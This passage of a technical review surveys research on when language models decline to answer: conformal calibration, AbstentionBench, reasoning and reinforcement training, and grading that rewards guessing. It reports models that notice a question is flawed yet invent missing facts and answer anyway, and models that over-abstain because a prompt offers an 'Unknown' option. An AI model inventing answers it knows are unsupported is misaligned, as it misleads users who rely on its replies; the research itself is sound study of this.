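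Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, look for a better complete answer instead of removing claims from a bad one. They score each claim assuming the earlier ones are true, then multiply the scores, so three claims scoring 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.68. The system releases an answer only if its product reaches a calibrated threshold. They also add an abstention that always passes, for prompts where the model has no good enough answer. The guarantee limits a loss, such as the rate of responses with a false claim, averaged over new prompts, calibration data and the random choice of answer. On biographies and mathematics problems, the method met its targets and produced more useful responses than claim removal, especially where claims depended on one another.

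### Declining whole answers

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues come closest to the classical reject option. Their system releases one answer or says "I don't know". A wrong answer has a loss of 1, while a right answer and an abstention both have a loss of 0. They choose the lowest confidence threshold λ for which

(*n* / (*n* + 1)) · *L*(λ) + 1 / (*n* + 1) ≤ α,

where *L*(λ) is the average loss on the *n* calibration questions. With 99 questions and α = 5%, this allows four wrong answers, since (4 + 1)/100 is exactly 5%. The average loss on new questions from the same source is then at most α.

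This limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, which can be far below the selective risk. If a system answers 40% of questions with a selective risk of 12.5%, its wrong answers make up only 5% of all questions. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues chose their measure because a higher threshold can never increase it. Selective risk can rise when a higher threshold removes a right answer, and they argue that Geifman and El-Yaniv's search may therefore miss a valid threshold.

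They tested Google's Gemini Pro on TriviaQA, which has short answers, and on Temporal Sequences, which often gets long ones. Temporal Sequences asks when a person could have visited a place, given where others saw them. The table shows results with the largest calibration sets, of 800 and 3,200 questions. The last column is the third column divided by the share of questions answered.

| Confidence score | Questions declined | Wrong, share of all questions | Wrong, share of answers given |
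|---|---|---|---|
| **Temporal Sequences, limit 5%** | | | |
| Expected match count | 33% | 3.5% | 5% |
| Match count | 41% | 1.5% | 3% |
| Sequence probability | 61% | 3.8% | 10% |
| **TriviaQA, limit 10%** | | | |
| Expected match count | 65% | 7.1% | 20% |
| Match count | 100% | 0% | – |
| Sequence probability | 54% | 6.2% | 14% |

All six rows are within the limit. On the long answers, the model declined nearly twice as many questions using sequence probability as it did using the expected match count, and the answers it released were wrong about twice as often. Using the match count, it declined every TriviaQA question, because even the answers with the most support were wrong too often to meet the limit. With a limit of 20% instead of 10%, it declined only 12% of the TriviaQA questions using the expected match count.

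The guarantee also depends on how accurately answers are marked. When Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 Temporal Sequences answers by hand, they found that a standard word-overlap score had misclassified 45. They used Gemini as the marker instead, with a cutoff that produced four mistakes, and calculated that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher than the measured one. A 5% limit on measured errors might therefore allow a true error rate of up to 10%.

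### Who the average covers

A guarantee that holds 90% of the time on average can hold 99% of the time on common topics and 81% on rare ones, if each makes up half of the questions. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found this problem in Mohri and Hashimoto's method. They sorted the subjects of more than 8,000 short GPT-3.5 biographies by how often people viewed their Wikipedia pages. The filtered biographies were substantially less reliable for people with few views, who were probably rare in the training data.

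No method can guarantee the same reliability for every possible prompt without making strong assumptions or giving useless answers. Cherian and colleagues instead guarantee it for each group in a list chosen in advance, such as medical topics. The cutoff varies with features of the prompt, and if the groups don't overlap, this amounts to calibrating each one separately. In the biographies, their method reached its target at every level of popularity by keeping more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones. However, they set a loose target, allowing up to three false claims per biography, because their confidence scores were so weakly related to the truth.

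They also found that on medical questions, a filter set to give a 90% chance of no unsupported claim kept only 24% of the claims when it used Mohri and Hashimoto's repetition score. A combination of four scores, trained to keep as many claims as possible, raised this to 39%.

Cherian and colleagues then varied the guaranteed probability that a response contains no unsupported claims, so that most responses kept at least 70% of their claims. Filtering to meet a 90% guarantee would have removed nearly all of a short GPT-3.5 paragraph on how often people need a shingles vaccine, while a 63% guarantee left it almost whole. The guaranteed probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and were well calibrated. The user gets a readable answer with an accurate warning about its reliability, but a medical answer with a 37% chance of containing an unsupported claim still needs checking.

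### When new questions differ from the calibration set

Exchangeability fails easily in practice. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) lists differently phrased questions, deliberate attacks and a change of model among the causes. A developer who replaces a model with a larger one must therefore recalibrate, and can't assume that the old threshold is conservative.

A conformal guarantee can fail even when the questions stay the same. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrated models under ordinary conditions and tested them under pressure to conform. With a target of 90%, the guarantee failed for three of four models, even when each had its own calibration. A standard repair gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones, but it had no effect because the questions hadn't changed. Calibrating on responses given under pressure brought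 the rate back to 90.0% and cut the rate of acting on wrong answers from 12.1% to 2.6%, but developers can do this only if they foresee the pressure.

### What a weak ranking costs, and what a larger model changes

A conformal guarantee holds even if the confidence score is random, but the system then has to withhold far more answers. Suppose the system may answer at most 5% of all questions wrongly. A model with 80% accuracy gets 20 questions in 100 wrong, so it has to withhold 15 of those answers. If its confidence score ranks every wrong answer below every correct one, it declines only those 15 questions. With a random score, only one in five declined questions would have been answered wrongly, on average, so it has to decline 75.

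| Model's accuracy | Declined with a perfect ranking | Declined with a random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15% | 75% |
| 90% | 5% | 50% |
| 95% | 0% | 0% |

These figures leave out the small correction for the size of the calibration set. If a larger model raises accuracy from 80% to 90%, it can answer twice as many questions under the same guarantee, even if its confidence scores are still random. As with the image networks, higher coverage alone doesn't show that a model's confidence has become better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

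At 95% accuracy, the model meets the limit even if it answers every question, so the quality of its confidence makes no difference. That quality matters again if users respond to better models by asking for fewer errors. With a limit of 1%, the same model would have to decline 4% of questions if its confidence ranked them perfectly, and 80% if the ranking were random.

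## Tests with unanswerable questions found little gain from size, 2025

SimpleQA and conformal calibration both use questions with known answers, but people often ask questions that have no answer or leave out something essential. The largest test of how models handle such questions is AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta released in 2025. They found that size had a weak effect, as mentioned in the first section, and that models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning were much worse at declining to answer. Other studies support the finding about reasoning more firmly than the one about size.

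### What AbstentionBench contains

Kirichenko and colleagues shortlisted 82 datasets from the literature on abstention and uncertainty and kept those in which declining to answer is sometimes the right response. They built three more by keeping only the final sentence of mathematics and science questions. The 20 datasets cover the six kinds of question described in the first section. One question is which country will host the 2050 Olympics, which nobody knows yet. Another is when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*, which has a false premise.

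The researchers describe the collection as having over 35,000 unanswerable questions, but that figure seems to include the answerable ones. Li, Zhou and colleagues audited the benchmark in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (June 2026) and counted 35,935 questions in all. Their results imply that about 47% of these, or roughly 17,000, are labeled as questions on which the model should abstain.

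A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judges whether each response is an abstention. "I don't know" counts, and so does asking for a missing detail, correcting a false premise or giving an answer with enough caveats. The judge matched the researchers' hand labels 88% of the time, and two larger judges matched them 88% and 89% of the time. The judge's instructions included the label for whether the model should abstain, which could have biased its verdicts. With this many errors, a gap of one or two points between models means little.

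Except for those about recent events, the unanswerable questions have no definite answer for anyone, so a model can do well on them without recognising the limits of its own knowledge. It might still invent answers to obscure factual questions. A later section covers AA-Omniscience, which tests for that. The 20 models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so developers have since replaced them.

### Size, accuracy and post-training

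Llama 3.1 comes in three sizes with similar training. The 8-billion-parameter version declined 66% of the questions it should have declined, the 70-billion version 64%, and the 405-billion version 68%. A fiftyfold increase in size raised this share, called abstention recall, by two points. Accuracy on the answerable questions rose by only four points, from 70% to 74%. Because size did little for either measure on these questions, the comparison is weak evidence that abstention lags accuracy.

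Results differed for Tülu 3, a series of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers started from the pretrained Llama 3.1 models and published a version after each stage of post-training, so Kirichenko and colleagues could measure the effect of each stage.

| Stage | Recall, 8 billion | Recall, 70 billion | Accuracy, 8 billion | Accuracy, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 44% | 49% | 42% | 50% |
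| Supervised fine-tuning on example responses | 43% | 57% | 65% | 70% |
| Preference training | 53% | 67% | 74% | 79% |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 51% | 66% | 75% | 79% |

After each stage of Tülu's post-training, the larger model's recall was 14 or 15 points higher than the smaller one's. Meta's own post-training raised the small Llama's recall from 44% to 66%, about the same as the large one's, so whether size helps seems to depend on the post-training. Tülu's training data included examples from one of the benchmark's sources, which may have raised its scores, but both sizes were trained on this data.

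Preference training added ten points of recall at both sizes, and reinforcement learning then removed one or two. The averages don't show that during supervised fine-tuning, recall fell sharply on questions with missing context while rising on most other kinds. The researchers suspect that the training examples included few questions with missing context.

No model led on every dataset. Qwen2.5 32B had the highest average recall, 71%, slightly ahead of the proprietary GPT-4o at 69%. Recall was nearly perfect on a small set of unknowable questions and close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with most of the patient's details removed.

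More accurate models weren't consistently better at declining. On GSM8K-Abstain, a set of school mathematics problems with and without their context, accuracy and recall rose together, perhaps because a model that can set up the calculation can also identify which number is missing. On FreshQA, which covers changing facts, more accurate models declined less. The researchers counted a question as unanswerable if its answer changed between late October and mid-December 2024, after the models' training data ended. A model that has learned more facts is more likely to have an outdated answer to give, which may explain this result.

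### Reasoning training lowered recall

By 2025, many developers were training models to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of these reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built on.

| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, built on it | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
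| s1.1, built on it | 80% | 43% |

Accuracy rose slightly, but recall fell by 20 and 28 percentage points, which average to the 24% drop that the researchers report. Recall also fell on mathematics and science questions, the subjects in which reasoning models usually do best.

One multiple-choice question was how fast the top of a ladder slides down when it is 3 metres above the ground. The question didn't give the ladder's length or the speed of its foot. s1.1 wrote in its reasoning that the length was missing, tried several lengths from other textbook problems, couldn't convincingly match any option, and chose 6√2 metres per second anyway. This was common. The judge found many more expressions of uncertainty when it read the reasoning as well as the final answers. But it also found them in the reasoning for answerable questions, so doubt in the reasoning is an unreliable sign that a question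 is flawed.

The test procedure may have exaggerated the drop. The researchers stopped the reasoning after about 4,000 tokens, and for s1.1 they then inserted "Final Answer:", which encourages a definite answer. Reasoning models don't always have low recall, as OpenAI's o1 had 66% recall and 80% accuracy. OpenAI hasn't released a version of o1 without the reasoning training, so outsiders can't measure the effect of that training.

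Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy on the mathematics and science sets, but its recall didn't improve on GSM8K-Abstain and fell on a set of flawed word problems. On graduate-level science questions, o1's recall was 63% at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high. On the two mathematics sets, its recall barely changed with effort.

A system prompt, a standing instruction given before the user's question, helped both ordinary and reasoning models. It told them to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient and to question false assumptions. Recall rose with little loss of precision. Kirichenko and colleagues consider the prompt useful in practice but doubt that it fixes how the models reason about uncertainty. The improvement shows that some failures came from models treating every question as a request for an answer, a possibility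 that the prompts in the *Nature* study had left open.

### Reinforcement learning on solvable problems

DeepSeek R1 Distill learned by imitating a larger reasoning model, so its low recall doesn't show the effect of reinforcement learning itself. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested that effect directly in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, training four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, all solvable. A right answer earned a reward of 1, and a wrong answer or a refusal earned 0. Every problem came with an instruction to write "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

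All four models declined 2% or fewer of 246 problems that people had confirmed to be unanswerable. On some tests, training had cut the refusal rate by more than 80%. One problem was to find the number erased from a list of consecutive whole numbers, given that the average of the rest is 35 7/17. It has many possible answers because it leaves out a fact from the original version, that the numbers start at 1. A trained model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

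Replacing a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones raised the refusal rate on the same test to between 73% and 90% in the three larger models. The drop in refusals therefore came from what the training rewarded, and reinforcement learning doesn't have to cause it.

Li and colleagues found a much smaller effect on AbstentionBench. They measured recall before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, using prompts that didn't mention abstaining.

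| Model | Change in recall |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | −17.2 points |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | −3.8 points |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | −3.3 points |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | −2.0 points |

The studies' results may differ partly because they counted abstentions differently. Shi and colleagues accepted only the exact words "I don't know" in the answer box, while AbstentionBench also counts caveats and requests for clarification. The loss was smaller in larger models, which suggests that size may offer some protection, but the model with by far the largest loss comes from a different family.

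### Noticing the flaw and answering anyway

The ladder example suggests that a model can detect a flaw and still answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues at Nanjing University looked for this pattern in five reasoning models (*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, 2025). They used problems from Shi and colleagues' collection and invited the models, in the prompt, to write "I don't know" and give a reason. The last column shows the results when they intervened during the reasoning.

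| Model | Accuracy, answerable problems | Declined, unanswerable problems | Declined, with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62% | 17% | 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 70% | 21% | 74% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 70% | 37% | 74% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61% | 47% | 75% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67% | 54% | 78% |

When the models failed to decline, they either invented the missing information and gave a complete solution, or repeated the same reasoning until they reached the limit of 10,000 tokens, often after noting that the problem couldn't be solved. In one case, a model invented a handling charge of $9.99 that appeared nowhere in the problem.

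Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed attempts at many points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the circular attempts, the model answered "I don't know" at least once. When asked why the problem was unanswerable, the models often gave the correct reason, but this second test is weaker because the question reveals that the problem has a flaw.

The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations to tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones. Accuracy rose as the reasoning went on, and for most models it exceeded 80% by the end, where guessing would give 50%. Such classifiers can succeed by detecting a question's topic, as Wagner's checks in the first section showed, but that can't explain these results because each unanswerable problem was an edited copy of an answerable one. The edits may have left other traces in the wording,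 but those would be present from the start, so they wouldn't easily explain why accuracy kept rising.

The intervention monitored the activations for this signal during reasoning and steered the model towards declining when the signal indicated a flawed problem. Accuracy on the answerable problems changed by less than 3 points in every model. The signal was therefore good enough to guide abstention, though the models weren't using it on their own.

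The study also offers some evidence that size helps. In each of the two Qwen pairs, the 14-billion-parameter model declined more of the unanswerable problems than the smaller model, by 16 points in one pair and 7 in the other. Accuracy on the answerable problems rose less, by about 1 and 6 points respectively. The gains were only about 2 points on an easier set of word problems, and two pairs that differ in size by a factor of two or less can't establish a trend.

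### Doubtful labels

If many of AbstentionBench's labels are wrong, a good model will lose points for sensible responses, and real differences between models may not show in the scores. Li and colleagues looked for wrong labels using four of their own models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They flagged every question on which all four disagreed with the label, then examined the worst datasets by hand.

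The share of flagged questions ranged from none to a third. It was 32.6% in MoralChoice, a set of moral dilemmas, 32.5% in MediQ, 11.1% in a set of reading-comprehension questions, and 0.9% in GSM8K-Abstain. Several of the problems are plain once one reads the questions:

- MoralChoice prompts tell the model to reply with only "A" or "B" and forbid openings such as "I cannot", yet the label expects the model to abstain. In one, a friend asks for help unloading a van full of stolen art. All four models chose to refuse the friend, and the label counts that as an error.
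- MediQ questions keep the first sentence of the patient's history. One mentions a 65-year-old woman with breast cancer and asks which operation removes the entire breast. The answer, mastectomy, doesn't depend on the deleted details.
- One reading question asks how many network technologies existed before 1973. Its label is "unanswerable", but the passage mentions about twenty.

MediQ is also the dataset on which Kirichenko and colleagues found recall close to zero, so some of that failure comes from the benchmark. The flagging method can also be wrong, because the four models had similar training and could make the same mistake. Li and colleagues treat a flag as a reason to check a label, not as proof of an error.

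They argue that the bad labels make the differences between training methods look smaller. To test this, they removed MoralChoice and MediQ and rescored five versions of a 14-billion-parameter model. The F1 score rose by about 5 points for every version. The gap in recall between the best and worst versions widened by only about 1 point, and the gap in F1 didn't widen at all. The bad labels clearly lower every version's score, but the evidence that they hide differences is thin. They rescored only one size of model, so the test can't show whether cleaner labels would reveal a benefit from size.

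On the original labels, Li and colleagues found a similarly weak effect of model size to the one Kirichenko and colleagues had found, this time alongside a large gain in accuracy. The table shows results for their Qwen3 models after standard supervised and reinforcement training in mathematics.

| Parameters | Mathematics accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 54.2% | 43.2% |
| 8 billion | 58.4% | 47.3% |
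| 14 billion | 67.2% | 45.2% |

Accuracy rose by 13 points and recall by 2. This is better evidence of a lag than the Llama comparison, although accuracy and recall were measured on different tests. With an added stage of preference training, recall rose by 7.5 points between the smallest and largest models, so here too the effect of size depended on the training.

### Questions for a household robot

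In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested models that answer questions about video from inside a home. They first asked 50 people to write questions for a household robot, and 32.4% of the 500 questions lacked information needed for an answer. Their benchmark, AbstainEQA, pairs 1,636 questions that a robot should decline with 1,636 that it can answer. For example, the robot should decline to say whether the bathroom floor is wet if it hasn't been in the bathroom.

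People declined 91% of the questions they should have declined. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, declined 43% of them. GPT-5 declined 22% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 1%. Models did worst when a question could refer to several objects, for example when it asked about "the white cabinet" in a room with more than one.

Wu and colleagues report that recall improves with size within a model family. Their figures for Qwen3-VL, a family of models that accept images, partly support this.

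| Parameters | Recall, ordinary version | Recall, reasoning version | Correct answers, ordinary version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 23.6% | 25.6% | 61.3% |
| 4 billion | 27.9% | 27.1% | 71.4% |
| 8 billion | 33.9% | 27.0% | 72.6% |
| 32 billion | 31.3% | 21.7% | 76.0% |

The ordinary version's recall rose 10 points up to 8 billion parameters and then fell slightly, while its answers kept getting more accurate. The reasoning version's recall barely rose and was lowest at the largest size. That fits the results on text, where reasoning training usually raised accuracy and lowered recall.

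Instructions had a larger effect than size. Instructions about the need to abstain raised a 7-billion-parameter model's recall from 29% to 76% but lowered its precision from 77% to 57%, so it now declined many questions it could have answered. Fine-tuning on examples raised recall to 83%, but a version trained without the video did just as well. The model had learned which wordings usually go with unanswerable questions, and its responses did not depend on the room shown in the video.

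### Declining because the option is there

A model can also achieve high recall by abstaining too readily. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied logic problems in which the model must decide whether a conclusion is true or false. The researchers later updated the study with three low-cost models from 2026: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

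With "Unknown" added as a third option, the models chose it on 34.5% of problems that had a definite answer, and accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 points. On problems whose correct answer was "Unknown", they chose it 85.1% of the time. The models could tell the two groups apart, but imperfectly. If half the problems were undecidable, about 71% of the "Unknown" responses would be right. On ordinary multiple-choice questions with four options, adding "Unknown" lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

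The models' responses depended mostly on whether they had a third option, and its wording hardly mattered. When the researchers replaced "Unknown" with a random word such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose it nearly as often, and one described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

Ling and colleagues then retested the models on the answerable problems they had declined, this time without the extra option. The models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If the models could solve some of these problems and guessed on the rest, they could solve about 32%, since 32% plus half of the remaining 68% is 66%. By this estimate, about a third of the unnecessary abstentions were on problems the models could solve. On the other two-thirds the models would have been guessing, so declining was reasonable even though the problems had answers.

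The models were poor at identifying why they had declined to answer. When prompted to choose whether a problem was unsolvable or just beyond their ability, they labeled it unsolvable at least 94.6% of the time. A user who trusted that label would look for a missing fact even when the model had failed to follow the logic.

In Google's Gemma 4 family, the smaller instruction-tuned models chose "Unknown" on answerable problems far more often than their pretrained counterparts. This gap nearly closed in the models with 26 and 31 billion parameters, which kept the accuracy gains from instruction tuning. AbstentionBench scores would barely reflect this improvement because the benchmark's main metric, recall, excludes answerable questions.

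## How training statistics and grading reward guessing

Some models in the previous section detected a flawed question and answered it anyway. The best-known explanation of why language models guess comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, then all at OpenAI, and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech. *Nature* published a revised version as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes some false statements unavoidable, and that ordinary grading then gives developers a reason to keep their models guessing.

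### Writing a true statement and recognising one

The first half of the argument links two tasks, generating a valid text and judging whether a given text is valid. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model that fails at judging must also fail at generating. They do this by turning the language model into a classifier:

1. Divide all plausible texts into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. "I don't know" counts as valid.
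2. Build a test. Half of its examples come from the same source as the training text, which the proof assumes to be free of errors, and half are errors picked at random.
3. Call a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors.
4. Measure how often this verdict is wrong.

The share of errors in what the model writes then satisfies

generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ,

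where δ measures miscalibration.

If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, a model with no information about it gives each date a probability of 1/365. One date is right and 364 are wrong. Because 1/365 is below the threshold of 1/364, the classifier rejects every date, including the true one, and its classification error is 50%. With δ at zero, the formula gives a generation error of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model actually names a wrong date 364 times out of 365.

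The factor of two arises because each wrong text makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model writes any wrong text the classifier accepts with a probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice as much. Rejected valid texts lead to errors through calibration. A calibrated model puts about as much total probability on texts below the threshold as the training source does. Valid texts below the threshold can account for very little of that probability, since each has at most 1/|*E*|, so most of it goes to errors.

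δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total the training source gives them. Pretraining should keep δ small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would lower the log loss. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is close to 1 unless the training text consists mostly of "I don't know".

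### Facts that appear once

For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on errors that one could estimate from the training data. The singleton rate is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. Up to some corrections, a calibrated pretrained model must err at least that often. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version that did not include prompts or abstentions.

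Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 800 are about celebrities, and the other 200 are about people whose birthday appears only once, perhaps in an obituary, so the singleton rate is 20%. By a rule that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of a sample made up of items that appear exactly once estimates how often the next draw will be something new. So about 20% of further birthday questions from this source will be about people whose birthdays aren't in the training text, and the model will get nearly all of those wrong. It could have memorised the 200 birthdays that appear once, and the bound doesn't imply that it gets them wrong.

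The full bound is

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where |*E*| is now the number of wrong answers to each question and *N* is the number of training examples. It holds with 99% probability. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates and perfect calibration, the guaranteed error rate is about 19% for a billion examples and 8% for a million. For ten thousand examples, the correction is larger than the singleton rate and the bound is empty. With enough data the bound is nearly exact, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is no more than slightly above the singleton rate.

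The proof assumes that each correct answer is random and unrelated to the others, that there is only one way to write it, and that new questions come from the same source as the training data. If a name or a date of death hints at a birthday, a model can do better than the bound. Errors in the training text or several wordings of each fact would probably make the model do worse.

Calibration is the assumption that developers can drop. Here it means matching the training text, including how often people write "I don't know" in it. A model that declines every question it can't answer is miscalibrated in this sense, though the confidence percentages it states could still be perfectly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that uses a question-and-answer database and a calculator, answers "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinates. In a talk also called *Why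 Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025) said that post-training could in principle reduce the error rate to zero.

### What a larger model changes

The bound has no term for model size, and Kalai and colleagues prove it for any learning algorithm. The central step in their proof is to suppose that the answers to the unseen questions are drawn at random after training. This would not change the model, so adding parameters cannot help it guess the answers.

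More training text can help if it repeats facts that used to appear only once, but it also adds new obscure facts. Developers usually increase data and parameters together, so the floor may move as models scale, even though adding parameters alone doesn't affect it.

Many errors lie above that floor, and a better model can remove them. An older model that uses only the previous two words can't determine whether "out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind", so it is wrong at least half the time on such sentences. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that spelling mistakes and unmatched brackets disappear with scale because spelling and bracket matching follow consistent patterns. Invented references are less clear-cut. Most publications are mentioned in several places, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models have often made up titles. Kalai and colleagues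 suggest that neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles, which a larger network might partly remedy.

The first half of the argument therefore predicts that pretrained models make fewer errors as they get larger, down to a minimum set by the data. It doesn't predict whether larger models will be better at identifying their own errors.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

On most tests a right answer scores 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. If the model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, guessing scores *p* on average, so it beats declining whenever *p* is above zero. On 3,650 questions about birthdays the model doesn't know, a model that guesses will get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong. A model that declines them all gets none wrong but ranks lower on accuracy.

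Kalai and colleagues propose to subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error, where *t* is the confidence the examiner wants. Answering then has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* exceeds *t*. Declining still earns 0, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above *t*.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
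|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

(The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for *t* = 0.75 as 2.) The resulting decision rule is Chow's rule with *d* = 1 − *t*. Giving *t* points for an abstention and nothing for an error leads to the same decisions.

Penalties for errors are not new, and Wei and colleagues had already suggested one for SimpleQA. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, as some school examinations do, and they call this an open rubric. The right penalty depends on the use, since a wrong acronym does less harm than a wrong weight limit for a lift, and a model can't adapt to a penalty it isn't given. With the penalty stated, one model could be the best at every penalty level, guessing when the penalty is low and declining when it is high. They call this behavioural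 calibration. They also want open rubrics in the main benchmarks, because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test.

### Ten benchmarks and two small models

To see how common the problem is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, from four prominent leaderboards of mid-2025. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help and 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors, so even there a made-up answer may score higher than an honest refusal.

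The sample is small, but it covers tests that developers quote when they release a model. Some testers openly encourage guessing. The research group Epoch AI uses Haas and colleagues' cleaned version of SimpleQA and tells models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers. This rubric openly sets a threshold of zero, and Kalai and colleagues would not object to it as a measure of knowledge.

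OpenAI showed the problem with ranking models by accuracy by comparing two of its own models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. The older model ranks higher on accuracy, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

The *Nature* paper repeated the comparison, calling the newer model GPT-5-mini, and then told both models always to give their best guess.

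| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no instruction | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, no instruction | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When both models guess, they show about equal knowledge, so most of the difference in how often they decline must come from something else. GPT-5-mini also mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. The instruction made it answer another 62% of the questions but raised the share of all questions it got right by only 6 percentage points, so roughly one in eleven of the extra answers was right. Without the instruction, 43% of its answers were right.

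### Telling four frontier models the penalty

The paper's main experiment, which Kalai and colleagues ran in February 2026, tested which kind of grading would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard. With this safeguard, the model answers each question twice, then checks whether the two answers agree. If they do, the system releases the first answer; otherwise it outputs "I don't know". The experiment used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

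They first asked the questions without mentioning scoring. They then added a rubric that gave credit for abstaining, equivalent to a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 for an error. At a penalty of 0, the rubric included an instruction never to abstain, so the safeguard picked the better of the two answers. Each cell gives the average score without the safeguard, then with it.

| Model | Penalty 0, not stated | Penalty 1, not stated | Penalty 0, stated | Penalty 1, stated |
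|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With ordinary accuracy grading (the first column of scores), the safeguard lowered every model's score by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who cares about rankings would leave it out. With a stated rubric, it raised every model's score at every penalty.

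Kalai and colleagues found that, in all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. Merely stating a penalty of 1 raised their scores at that penalty by 3 points (Gemini) to 20 points (Grok).

But they didn't adjust nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that declined every question would have scored higher. A model that answered only when its true chance of being right exceeded the threshold would score above zero on average. Even at a penalty of 1, Grok and Claude scored within a point of the same result whether they had the safeguard without the stated rubric or the stated rubric without the safeguard, and the other two scored higher with the safeguard alone.

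This experiment shows that open rubrics would make an existing safeguard look good. It involved no training, so it doesn't show whether training under those rubrics would make models better at declining to answer.

### Does the explanation predict a flat trend?

The grading argument applies equally to small and large models. If developers cared only about accuracy, models of every size would answer every question. But GPT-5-mini declines more than half of SimpleQA questions, and in 2024 the smaller Claude 3 models declined three-quarters of them. The argument therefore explains why the pressure to abstain is weak, but not how a particular developer responds to it.

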